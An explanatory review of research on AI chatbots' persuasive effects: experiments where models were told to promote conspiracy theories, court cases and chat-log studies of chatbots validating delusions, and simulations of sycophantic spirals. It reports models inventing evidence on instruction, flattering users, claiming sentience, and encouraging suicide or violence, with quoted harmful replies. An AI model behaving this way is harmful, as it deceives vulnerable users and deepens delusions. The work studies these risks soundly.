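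The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed nearly all the safeguards. Average belief started at 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In the second experiment, OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points, so its safeguards made almost no difference.

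None of the four experiments had a control group that talked about something else. The gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups in the first experiment is still a randomized comparison, but splitting it into a 12-point decrease and a 14-point increase assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable, because belief barely changed in the control groups of the earlier debunking studies.

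The average changes were similar, but large individual changes were more common in the debunking group. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people in that group moved by at least 40 points in the direction the chatbot argued, compared with 7 per cent in the promotion group. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to drop theirs almost completely. Some of this difference may come from the scale, because a group that starts at 55 has more room to fall than to rise. But the researchers found the same pattern in their fourth experiment.

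Participants also liked the promoting chatbot more than the debunking one. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger, found more of its information new and thought it more collaborative. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed more collaborative because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so only the debunking chatbot had to contradict them. Trust in AI rose in both groups, and slightly more among people the chatbot had misled.

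### Correction and the accuracy instruction

Before participants in the promotion group left, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false information. A second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The second experiment had a similar result.

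One participant in the second experiment began 49 per cent sure that the government uses chemical trails from aircraft to control behaviour. After talking with GPT-4o, this person was 99 per cent sure and called for people to stand up to those in power. After the correction, the rating fell to 10 per cent. A belief that rises and falls this much in one sitting is probably not yet settled, and the rating may partly reflect the last argument the person heard.

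In the third experiment the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, reducing belief by 11.0 points, but promotion raised it by only 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of the promotion conversations the model didn't really argue for the theory, and belief in it fell by 14.4 points. Even when the model did argue for the theory, the effect was only 64 per cent of the effect the same model had without the instruction.

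Promotion still worked to some degree, because a chatbot can mislead with true statements. It can select suggestive facts, omit context or place two facts side by side to imply a third. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Counting false claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the political experiments, will therefore miss some manipulation.

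The fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time under their developers' normal safeguards. Again the instructions allowed them to make up evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 pp | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 pp | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 pp | 88.6% |
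| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 pp | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but in early 2026 three of the four developers hadn't. When told to debunk the theory instead, Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

Participants in this experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the proportion of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised that proportion by less than nine points, an increase that could be due to chance. People may want more certainty before repeating a claim in public than before changing their belief rating on a slider. Because the posts were imaginary, the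 experiment can't show what participants would post on their own accounts.

Costello and colleagues pooled the experiments to see who was most easily persuaded. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in both directions. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less, which is weak evidence against the idea that regular use makes people easier to persuade. But they chose to use AI often, and may already have been harder to persuade.

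### From conspiracy theories to crisis cases

In the 2024 study, a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, such as those about the Illuminati, but researchers had instructed it to disagree with every treated participant. The instruction mattered a great deal, because in later experiments a model told to argue for conspiracy theories raised belief by about as much. The 2024 result may not carry over to users with private delusions, since in the crisis cases nobody had asked the chatbot to rebut anything and it often affirmed what the user already thought.

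Belief also fell in the version of the mechanism study where GPT-4 only offered facts, which is closer to everyday use. GPT-5.2 argued for accuracy even against its instructions. Some models may therefore correct a false belief without being asked, at least in a first conversation about a theory on which plenty of evidence exists. But no one has published a rebuttal of a particular user's belief that he has made a secret mathematical discovery, or that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission. If a lack of facts did cause the smaller effect for recent events, such beliefs should be even harder to argue against.

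Reductions in belief lasted at least two months, but nobody knows how long the increases would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them within the same session for ethical reasons. Those corrections dealt with ideas that people had held for a few minutes, whereas someone who has spent a year building a belief with a chatbot may have given up friends or work for it. That person would also have to agree to talk with a critic, and Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk with a debunking chatbot.

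The promotion experiments are an equally weak basis for alarm about breakdowns. Most of the models had permission to lie, and the participants started out undecided. In the first experiment, the average person went from 55 to about 69 on a scale where 75 means "probably true". The researchers measured belief, trust and willingness to post, but not whether anyone slept less, stopped seeing friends or quit a medicine. A person can become 14 points more confident that the government is hiding something without any of these changes in daily life.

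## The case for crisis cases: chat logs, court filings and clinical records

The promotion experiments ended with a correction before anyone could act on a new belief, but in the crisis cases people did act. Among the users whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, one decided to tell space agencies about a way of seeing into the future, another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and a third died by suicide.

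The best reason to start from crisis cases when judging the risk of manipulation is that the people in them were using commercial products with whatever safeguards the developers had built in. The persuasion experiments measured opinions, intentions and small donations, and their results gave no indication that a chatbot might agree with a man that his mother was trying to poison him. A single authentic transcript can show that a publicly available chatbot did this, however unusual the man was. It's harder to show that the chatbot's words caused what he did next.

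The earliest warning came from the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. In 2023 he suggested that conversations with generative AI could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models. He reasoned that the exchanges seem real but few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia.

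### Four cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say he began using ChatGPT for homework and came to depend on it over several months. According to AFP's *California parents blame ChatGPT for son's suicide*, their complaint quotes messages in which the chatbot told Adam that he didn't owe anyone survival and offered to help write a suicide note. His parents also allege that it gave him practical help in his last conversation with it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded with a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve.

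In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company argued that the parents had quoted selected passages, that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it. Both sides agree that he talked with ChatGPT about suicide before he died, but they disagree about how those conversations affected him.

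Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology manager in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent months talking to ChatGPT about a supposed plot against him and had posted videos of the exchanges online. The chatbot told him he wasn't crazy and took seriously his suspicion that his mother had tried to poison him. The videos make this part of the case unusually easy to verify. But Soelberg had a long history of mental instability, and nobody can say whether he would have killed his mother without the chatbot. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

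Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family says in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) that for nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework, hiking routes and classic cars. In January he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked the chatbot whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death, although his age was available to it. They say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody.

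According to the family, the police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named prolonged philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. If this is in the police report, it's stronger evidence than the parents' own belief, though not proof. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the two organisations representing the family, claims in a press release that ChatGPT led him into these conversations "unprompted", but the family's timeline begins with his own question about Stoicism. Only the full log could show who changed the subject afterwards.

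In June, OpenAI had responded to a similar lawsuit over the death of Alice Carrier, a Canadian web developer. The company said Carrier's conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available (Hamit, 2026, *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*). OpenAI also said it trains its models to direct people who express an intent to harm themselves to real-world support. Habib's conversations took place in 2026, months after the company had announced plans for better safeguards.

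Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, survived his crisis. The New York Times reported that in May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened the security of the internet. He asked the chatbot dozens of times whether he was deluded, and it kept reassuring him. His belief collapsed after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly wrong. That fits the debunking experiments, but Brooks had to leave his ChatGPT conversation to find a chatbot that disagreed with him. He sued OpenAI in November 2025, and the company said it was reviewing the details of his suit and the six others filed with it.

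### The lawsuits in California

Those seven suits concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs' central claim is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The Raines, who had sued earlier, argue that the company could have cut off conversations about self-harm, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material.

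In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review reports in *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the suit Brooks had filed in Los Angeles. Coordination lets one judge handle questions that similar cases share. It doesn't mean the judge has accepted any of the allegations.

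The proceeding had grown to 18 suits by June 2026, according to Carrier's lawyers. In October, Tech Justice Law filed three more that it expects to join them. One is the Habib case, and the other two concern adults who say months of using ChatGPT made them psychotic and who are now recovering. None of the coordinated cases appears to have gone to trial by mid-October 2026.

Lawyers write court filings to win. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the motion that led to the consolidation order "a partisan presentation". The motion described eight cases, five of them involving the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. A lawyer choosing a few lines from thousands of messages will choose the worst ones and may leave out every message with advice to get help.

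The messages quoted in court filings are probably real, because OpenAI can check them against its own records and a lawyer therefore has little reason to invent any. Selective quotation can still give a false impression of the whole conversation, but some replies are alarming in any context. An offer to help with a suicide note is alarming even if the chatbot has already recommended a crisis line 100 times. Researchers still need complete logs to judge how a conversation affected someone, because they can't tell from its worst moments alone.

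### How Moore and colleagues read 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues used chat logs submitted by users rather than lawyers' excerpts, although some users submitted only one conversation. They collected the logs between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the messages whose model could be identified from the files, 81 per cent came from conversations with GPT-4o and 11.8 per cent from conversations with its successor, GPT-5. The largest log contained 121,415 messages over 583 days, and the longest single conversation had 5,067 messages. Two users accounted for almost half of all the messages. To keep those two from dominating the results, the researchers calculated most rates for each user first and then averaged them.

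The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes for things that users and chatbots did. They then reduced these to 28, covering sycophancy, relationships, delusions, mental health and harm. Another language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the team required a 9 for suicide, violence and a few others.

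To check the model's work, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, with three people reading each one. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9 per cent of the time. It missed few messages that people thought should count but flagged many that they thought shouldn't. Its reliability varied widely between codes.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
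|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Used themes of awakening or consciousness | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
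| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figures for sentience and romance are therefore fairly trustworthy, though each code was tested on only 20 messages. The figure for grand significance may be much too high, although the human raters also disagreed about what counted.

Moore and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, though elsewhere in the paper they put it at more than 70 per cent. Their definition is broad enough that a chatbot can meet it by only restating what the user has said, or by offering the encouragement many people would expect from an assistant. The researchers had no ordinary logs for comparison, and they warn that their codes also fit conversations without delusions. The 80 per cent figure describes what these users read, but it can't show that their chatbots were more sycophantic than anyone else's.

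The individual histories show in more detail how the delusions grew. One user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love with that character. Another started with career advice and moved on to spiritual life and romance. A third showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked to suppress. This gave the user a reason to distrust the people who could have helped them check the chatbot's claims.

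### Romance, sentience and long conversations

All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed romantic interest in it at least once, and 15 expressed romantic interest in five or more messages. The chatbots often expressed romantic interest too. In the three messages after a user did so, the chatbot's odds of doing the same were 7.4 times their usual level, and its odds of claiming or implying sentience were 3.9 times their usual level.

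These messages were also more common in long conversations. For each code, Moore and colleagues used a regression to predict how many messages would follow a given message, comparing messages at the same relative position (halfway through, for example). After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for more than twice as many messages as it did after other messages. Claims of sentience by the chatbot were also associated with substantially longer conversations.

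The calculation shows that romance and claims of sentience appear more often in long conversations. It leaves open whether they make conversations longer, so it does not predict that a declaration of love will keep a user talking. Once relative position is fixed, the number of remaining messages depends only on the length of the whole conversation. For example, a message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has about 500 messages left, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has about 10.

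### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The table gives the estimated share of these messages that drew each kind of chatbot response within the next three messages. One message could draw more than one kind of response.

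| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one passage the researchers say that chatbots encouraged violence in 17 per cent of cases instead of a third, perhaps because they confused the share of replies that encouraged violence with the share that discouraged it. Both figures may be unreliable, because the researchers didn't check every reply by hand. In their test sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten messages the model had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and three of the ten flagged for violence. The percentages also describe very few people, since only three users sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent that many violent ones.

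Some of the replies are evidence of risk even without statistics, because a safeguard that fails once, with a person who means to carry out a threat, can lead to a death even if it works in every other conversation. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and said that if he still wanted to "burn them" afterward, he should do it with her beside him.

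Moore and colleagues included only logs with reported harm and signs of delusion, so their rates can't be generalized to all chatbot users. The replies in those logs are still real, and accident investigators also study only crashes. The selection would be a serious problem if Moore and colleagues claimed to have found what separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, but they explicitly make no such claim.

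The logs also weaken OpenAI's defence that harmful conversations happened on older versions. Moore and colleagues found that sycophancy and delusions continued with GPT-5, although they had too little data to say whether it was better or worse than GPT-4o.

### The feedback-loop account

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation of how a chatbot could make a user's belief worse even if it mostly agrees with what the user already believes. *Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, in which one person's false belief grows as the other reinforces it.

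In Dohnány and colleagues' account, chatbots learn to agree with users during training. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that support what they already think. When a user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more confident and writes more about it. Because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, these messages make further agreement more likely. The researchers call the result an "echo chamber of one", in which the user loses touch with people who might have disagreed.

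The theory predicts that personalization will make the problem worse, because a chatbot that remembers more about a user has more to echo. It also holds that harm can occur without false information in the first message or any intention to deceive. Two clinicians who helped develop the theory say they have seen similar dynamics in British patients who used chatbots heavily while becoming psychotic or manic. But those patients may have used chatbots heavily because they were becoming ill.

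Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested the theory on the logs of the same 19 users. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages and 15.3 per cent of the users' messages did. They then built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with each turn.

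Their main test compared two versions of this model. In one, users and chatbots influenced each other. In the other, the chatbot could echo the user but not influence what the user wrote next. The two-way version fitted the logs far better. The test statistic was 2,988, when chance alone would rarely produce a value above 8. The researchers also estimated how long each kind of influence lasted and how much it built up, on average, over the conversations.

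| Influence | Time for half of it to fade | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 turns | about 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 turns | about 1.5 times |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 turns | about 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.52 turns | about 3 times |

A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect, but the effect faded fastest. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest cumulative influence on what it said later. Once a chatbot has told someone that they can travel faster than light, it tends to stay consistent with that claim. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

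This is better evidence than a collection of anecdotes because it uses the order of the messages. If the chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's next message, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict, the chatbot may be influencing the user. But a change of topic, such as from cooking to cosmic destiny, can produce the same pattern, because both sides will then write more delusional messages even if neither has changed the other's mind.

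The labelling may add to the problem, because the language model that labelled each message also read the three messages before it. An obviously delusional message could therefore make the next one look delusional too, which would create some of the short-term influence that the researchers measured. Even by their estimates, half of a chatbot message's influence on the user disappears within one turn, and the influence lasts over a conversation only because the chatbot keeps sending more such messages. Because the labels are based on what people wrote, the researchers also can't distinguish a user whose conviction is growing from one who is merely staying on the subject.

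The result is evidence for the feedback loop but doesn't prove that it exists. An experiment that made some chatbots encourage delusions would be a much better test, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical.

### What psychiatrists wrote down

Moore and colleagues had the conversations but, in most cases, no diagnosis. Psychiatric records draw on a clinician's examination of the patient, but they seldom include the conversation.

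In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of a large Danish psychiatric service for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. According to PsyPost, they got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently, discussed any disagreements, and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health.

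Staff had no standard question about chatbots, so the notes probably left out most patients who used one without trouble, and must also have missed some whose chatbot use harmed them. The notes therefore don't show that chatbots harm 30 per cent of the psychiatric patients who use them. The notes also described less worrying uses, such as companionship, and 20 patients had used a chatbot for practical tasks more likely to help than to harm.

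In *New research*, Aarhus University's announcement of the study, Østergaard says that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating grandiose delusions and paranoia. He advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious. The number of worrying notes clearly rose over time, but so did the use of chatbots and, presumably, clinicians' awareness of the problem. Østergaard had suggested this danger in 2023, so he may have been more likely than other psychiatrists to see it in an ambiguous note. The study's main value is that clinicians recorded its cases during routine care, with no journalist or lawyer looking for a story.

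A newer American study separates kinds of cases that the phrase "AI psychosis" runs together. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 about patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They set aside patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, since a person can believe that an AI is controlling them without ever having talked with one. They sorted the cases in which a chatbot had made psychosis worse by its role:

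- a catalyst, which brings on symptoms in someone who was previously healthy
- an amplifier, which validates distorted ideas that were already there
- a coauthor, which develops a harmful story together with the patient
- an object, which becomes what the delusion is about

Only the first of these would make the chatbot responsible for the illness itself. Allan Brooks's chatbot may have been a catalyst, while Soelberg's seems more like an amplifier, though one chatbot can play several roles for the same person.

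A case report can show in detail how a chatbot may amplify a psychotic episode. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The psychiatrists attributed his mania to a substance he had taken, so the chatbot wasn't the main cause. But his chat history contained replies that appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. If a chatbot persuades a manic patient to ignore his doctors, it can make the outcome worse even if it didn't start the episode.

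In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, other clinicians describe a slower process in which a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Before reaching that point, a user may sleep badly, withdraw from other people and think about little except the chatbot. These changes can happen even if no single message looks unsafe, so a safety test that scores one reply at a time could miss them.

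None of these records has a control group, and *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that such evidence can suggest mechanisms but "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". Another reason for caution is that patients in earlier decades believed radio and television were sending them personal messages, as Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. Few psychiatrists would conclude that television caused those illnesses. On this view, someone who would once have heard secret messages in the news now finds them in ChatGPT.

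Carlbring and Andersson don't think this makes chatbots harmless. They note that chatbots sometimes encourage a user's delusion, whereas a therapist supports the patient, gently challenges the delusion and tries not to collude with it. The comparison with television is also weakest on what matters most for manipulation, which is who writes the message. A man who believed a newsreader was speaking to him had to supply the message himself, but Soelberg could ask ChatGPT whether he was right about his mother and get an answer written for him.

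## The case that they are different processes: persuasion and validation

The third view of the evidence is that persuasion experiments and crisis cases involve separate processes. In most of the experiments, researchers decided what the chatbot would argue for, and it kept arguing for that even if the participant disagreed. In most crisis cases, the user sets the direction and the chatbot agrees, so there is little resistance to overcome. Stein-Erik Soelberg, for example, already suspected his mother when he asked ChatGPT about her.

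If that is right, a 10-point effect in an experiment on railway policy doesn't predict how far a chatbot could shift the views of someone looking for agreement. The effect on that person could be larger, because a user who hears agreement has no reason to argue back, or smaller, because agreement may add nothing to what the user already thinks.

### Why an average can hide validation

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that a neighbour is spying on them. Half start at 40 and half at 60.

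| | Started at 40 | Started at 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| After a chatbot argues that the neighbour is spying | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| After a chatbot agrees with whatever each person leans towards | 30 | 70 | 50 |

Both chatbots moved every person by 10 points, but the average alone would show no effect for the agreeable one. To detect validation, researchers have to ask each person which way they lean and then check whether people on opposite sides move further apart.

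A chatbot may also shift towards the user's opinion. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider a controversial topic by either reading a statement about it or debating it with a chatbot that took a position. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stated position moved towards theirs. This drift may matter a great deal in crisis cases, but most persuasion experiments limit it by telling the chatbot to keep arguing for its side.

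### How agreement can strengthen a belief

Agreement is evidence only if it depends on whether the belief is true. Suppose a sensible friend agrees with you 60 per cent of the time when you are right and 40 per cent of the time when you are wrong. The friend's agreement is then 1.5 times as likely if you are right. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, you multiply the odds that the belief is true by the likelihood ratio.

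Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour is spying has odds of 1 to 9. If this person tells a chatbot about the suspicion ten times, and treats each affirmation as if it came from the sensible friend, the calculation is:

new odds = 1/9 × 1.5¹⁰ = 1/9 × 57.7 = 6.4

Odds of 6.4 to 1 are a probability of about 87 per cent, so the person has gone from doubt to high confidence without learning anything about the neighbour.

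The mistake is to assume that the chatbot would have agreed less often if the suspicion were false. Agreement from a chatbot that always agrees has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way. If the chatbot agrees automatically 80 per cent of the time and otherwise judges like the friend, it will agree with 92 per cent of true beliefs and 88 per cent of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05.

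| What the user assumes about the chatbot | Likelihood ratio | Belief after 1 affirmation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It judges like a sensible friend | 1.5 | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| It agrees automatically 80% of the time | 1.05 | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| It always agrees | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbot could send the same messages in all three rows. The result depends on how much the user discounts them. The calculation treats the ten affirmations as independent, although a chatbot that has agreed once will probably agree again for the same reason.

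### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this idea in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user starts out 50 per cent sure of a false claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous. In each round she says that the claim is true or false, and the surer she is of one answer, the more often she gives it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what she has just said, inventing evidence if necessary. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and speaks again.

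The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99 per cent sure of the false claim. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was sycophantic in every reply. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies raised the rate detectably.

The simulated chatbot does not aim to convince the user of anything, but its support sets off the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. To test whether this loop mattered, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said, and found that it misled fewer users.

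Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but didn't end them, because it could still select which truths to mention. Making the simulated user suspicious, so that she estimated the chatbot's sycophancy from its replies, worked better. She remained at some extra risk when up to half of the replies were sycophantic, but beyond that the risk declined because she noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot. They cite a study that found leading models give sycophantic replies 50 to 70 per cent of the time, which is about where the simulated user's risk starts to decline.

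The simulation shows that a spiral can happen without a foolish user or a chatbot with a goal. Because the researchers chose the numbers, it can't show how often real people spiral. Spirals are also less likely in the simulation when the user starts out strongly doubting the suspicion. A simulated user who thought a suspicion had a 10 per cent chance of being true would voice the opposite view nine times out of ten, and the chatbot would mostly reassure her. The person in the worked example reached 87 per cent only by raising the suspicion every time. Anxious people may well do that, but then what they keep bringing up is part of the explanation.

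### Guessing a rule with ChatGPT's model

Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea on people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They first proved that if a chatbot supplies only examples that fit each user's guess, the average belief in a group of rational but unsuspecting users stays the same, while each user grows surer of a guess that may be wrong. The average hides these changes, as it did in the neighbour example.

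In their experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, then received another sequence from a chatbot. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which sequences to choose, people mostly kept their first idea. Only 5.9 per cent found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot instead gave random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

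The effect didn't require flattery. A chatbot can offer 8-10-12 to someone who has guessed "goes up by two" without saying anything false or complimenting them. The difference between the groups was partly due to the puzzle, because a random sequence immediately shows that this guess is wrong. More people in the random group also left before giving a final confidence rating (16.1 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in the group whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses). The puzzle also has no bearing on anyone's sense of who they are.

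### Approval in real conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a subject that people care about more. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers then asked 800 American adults to recall a real conflict, such as one about leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. Each discussed the conflict with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version of the model instructed to treat their behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to a 2025 preprint of the paper. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often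 as leading commercial chatbots do.

| Outcome (7-point scales) | Approving minus disapproving chatbot | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.45 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |

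The difference in feeling right would be about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, read a single reply and wrote to the other person in it. Half of those who read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who read a disapproving one. Telling participants whether the reply came from an AI or a person did not detectably change these effects on their judgement.

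These results show that approval from a chatbot can affect how people intend to treat others. But Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the 17-point gap may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people feel worse about themselves. A neutral comparison seems feasible because *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides.

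The experiment is also a less direct test of validation than it seems. The approving chatbot always took the position that the participant had behaved well, so if someone arrived feeling guilty, it argued against the guilt. That is persuasion towards a flattering conclusion. Because the researchers didn't measure how right people felt before the conversation, the results can't show how much of the effect came from such participants.

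### When an agreeable chatbot also informs

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked people which way they were leaning. Their 1,500 participants each made 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or what the stock market would do. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned people to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

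The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the choices varied) closer together after using it than those who had no chat. The more sycophantic chatbot favoured supporting arguments by 59 points, and its users converged less, but they did not end up clearly further apart than people with no chatbot.

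Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people's views further apart. It instead brought them closer together, most likely because its replies, though slanted, still raised points that people had missed. In tasks with a correct answer, people's accuracy improved.

This is the best evidence against the assumption that validation normally makes people more extreme. It also supports part of the third view, because extra agreement did move choices towards the user's leaning, but the information in the replies had a larger effect in the opposite direction. It is uncertain whether information would also outweigh agreement in a crisis case. A chatbot can mention the well-known risks of an investment, but nine of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' logs had developed novel pseudoscientific theories, which nobody else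 may have examined.

Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the approving chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. These results may not conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. People may prefer approval to condemnation without wanting more flattery than an ordinary chatbot gives them.

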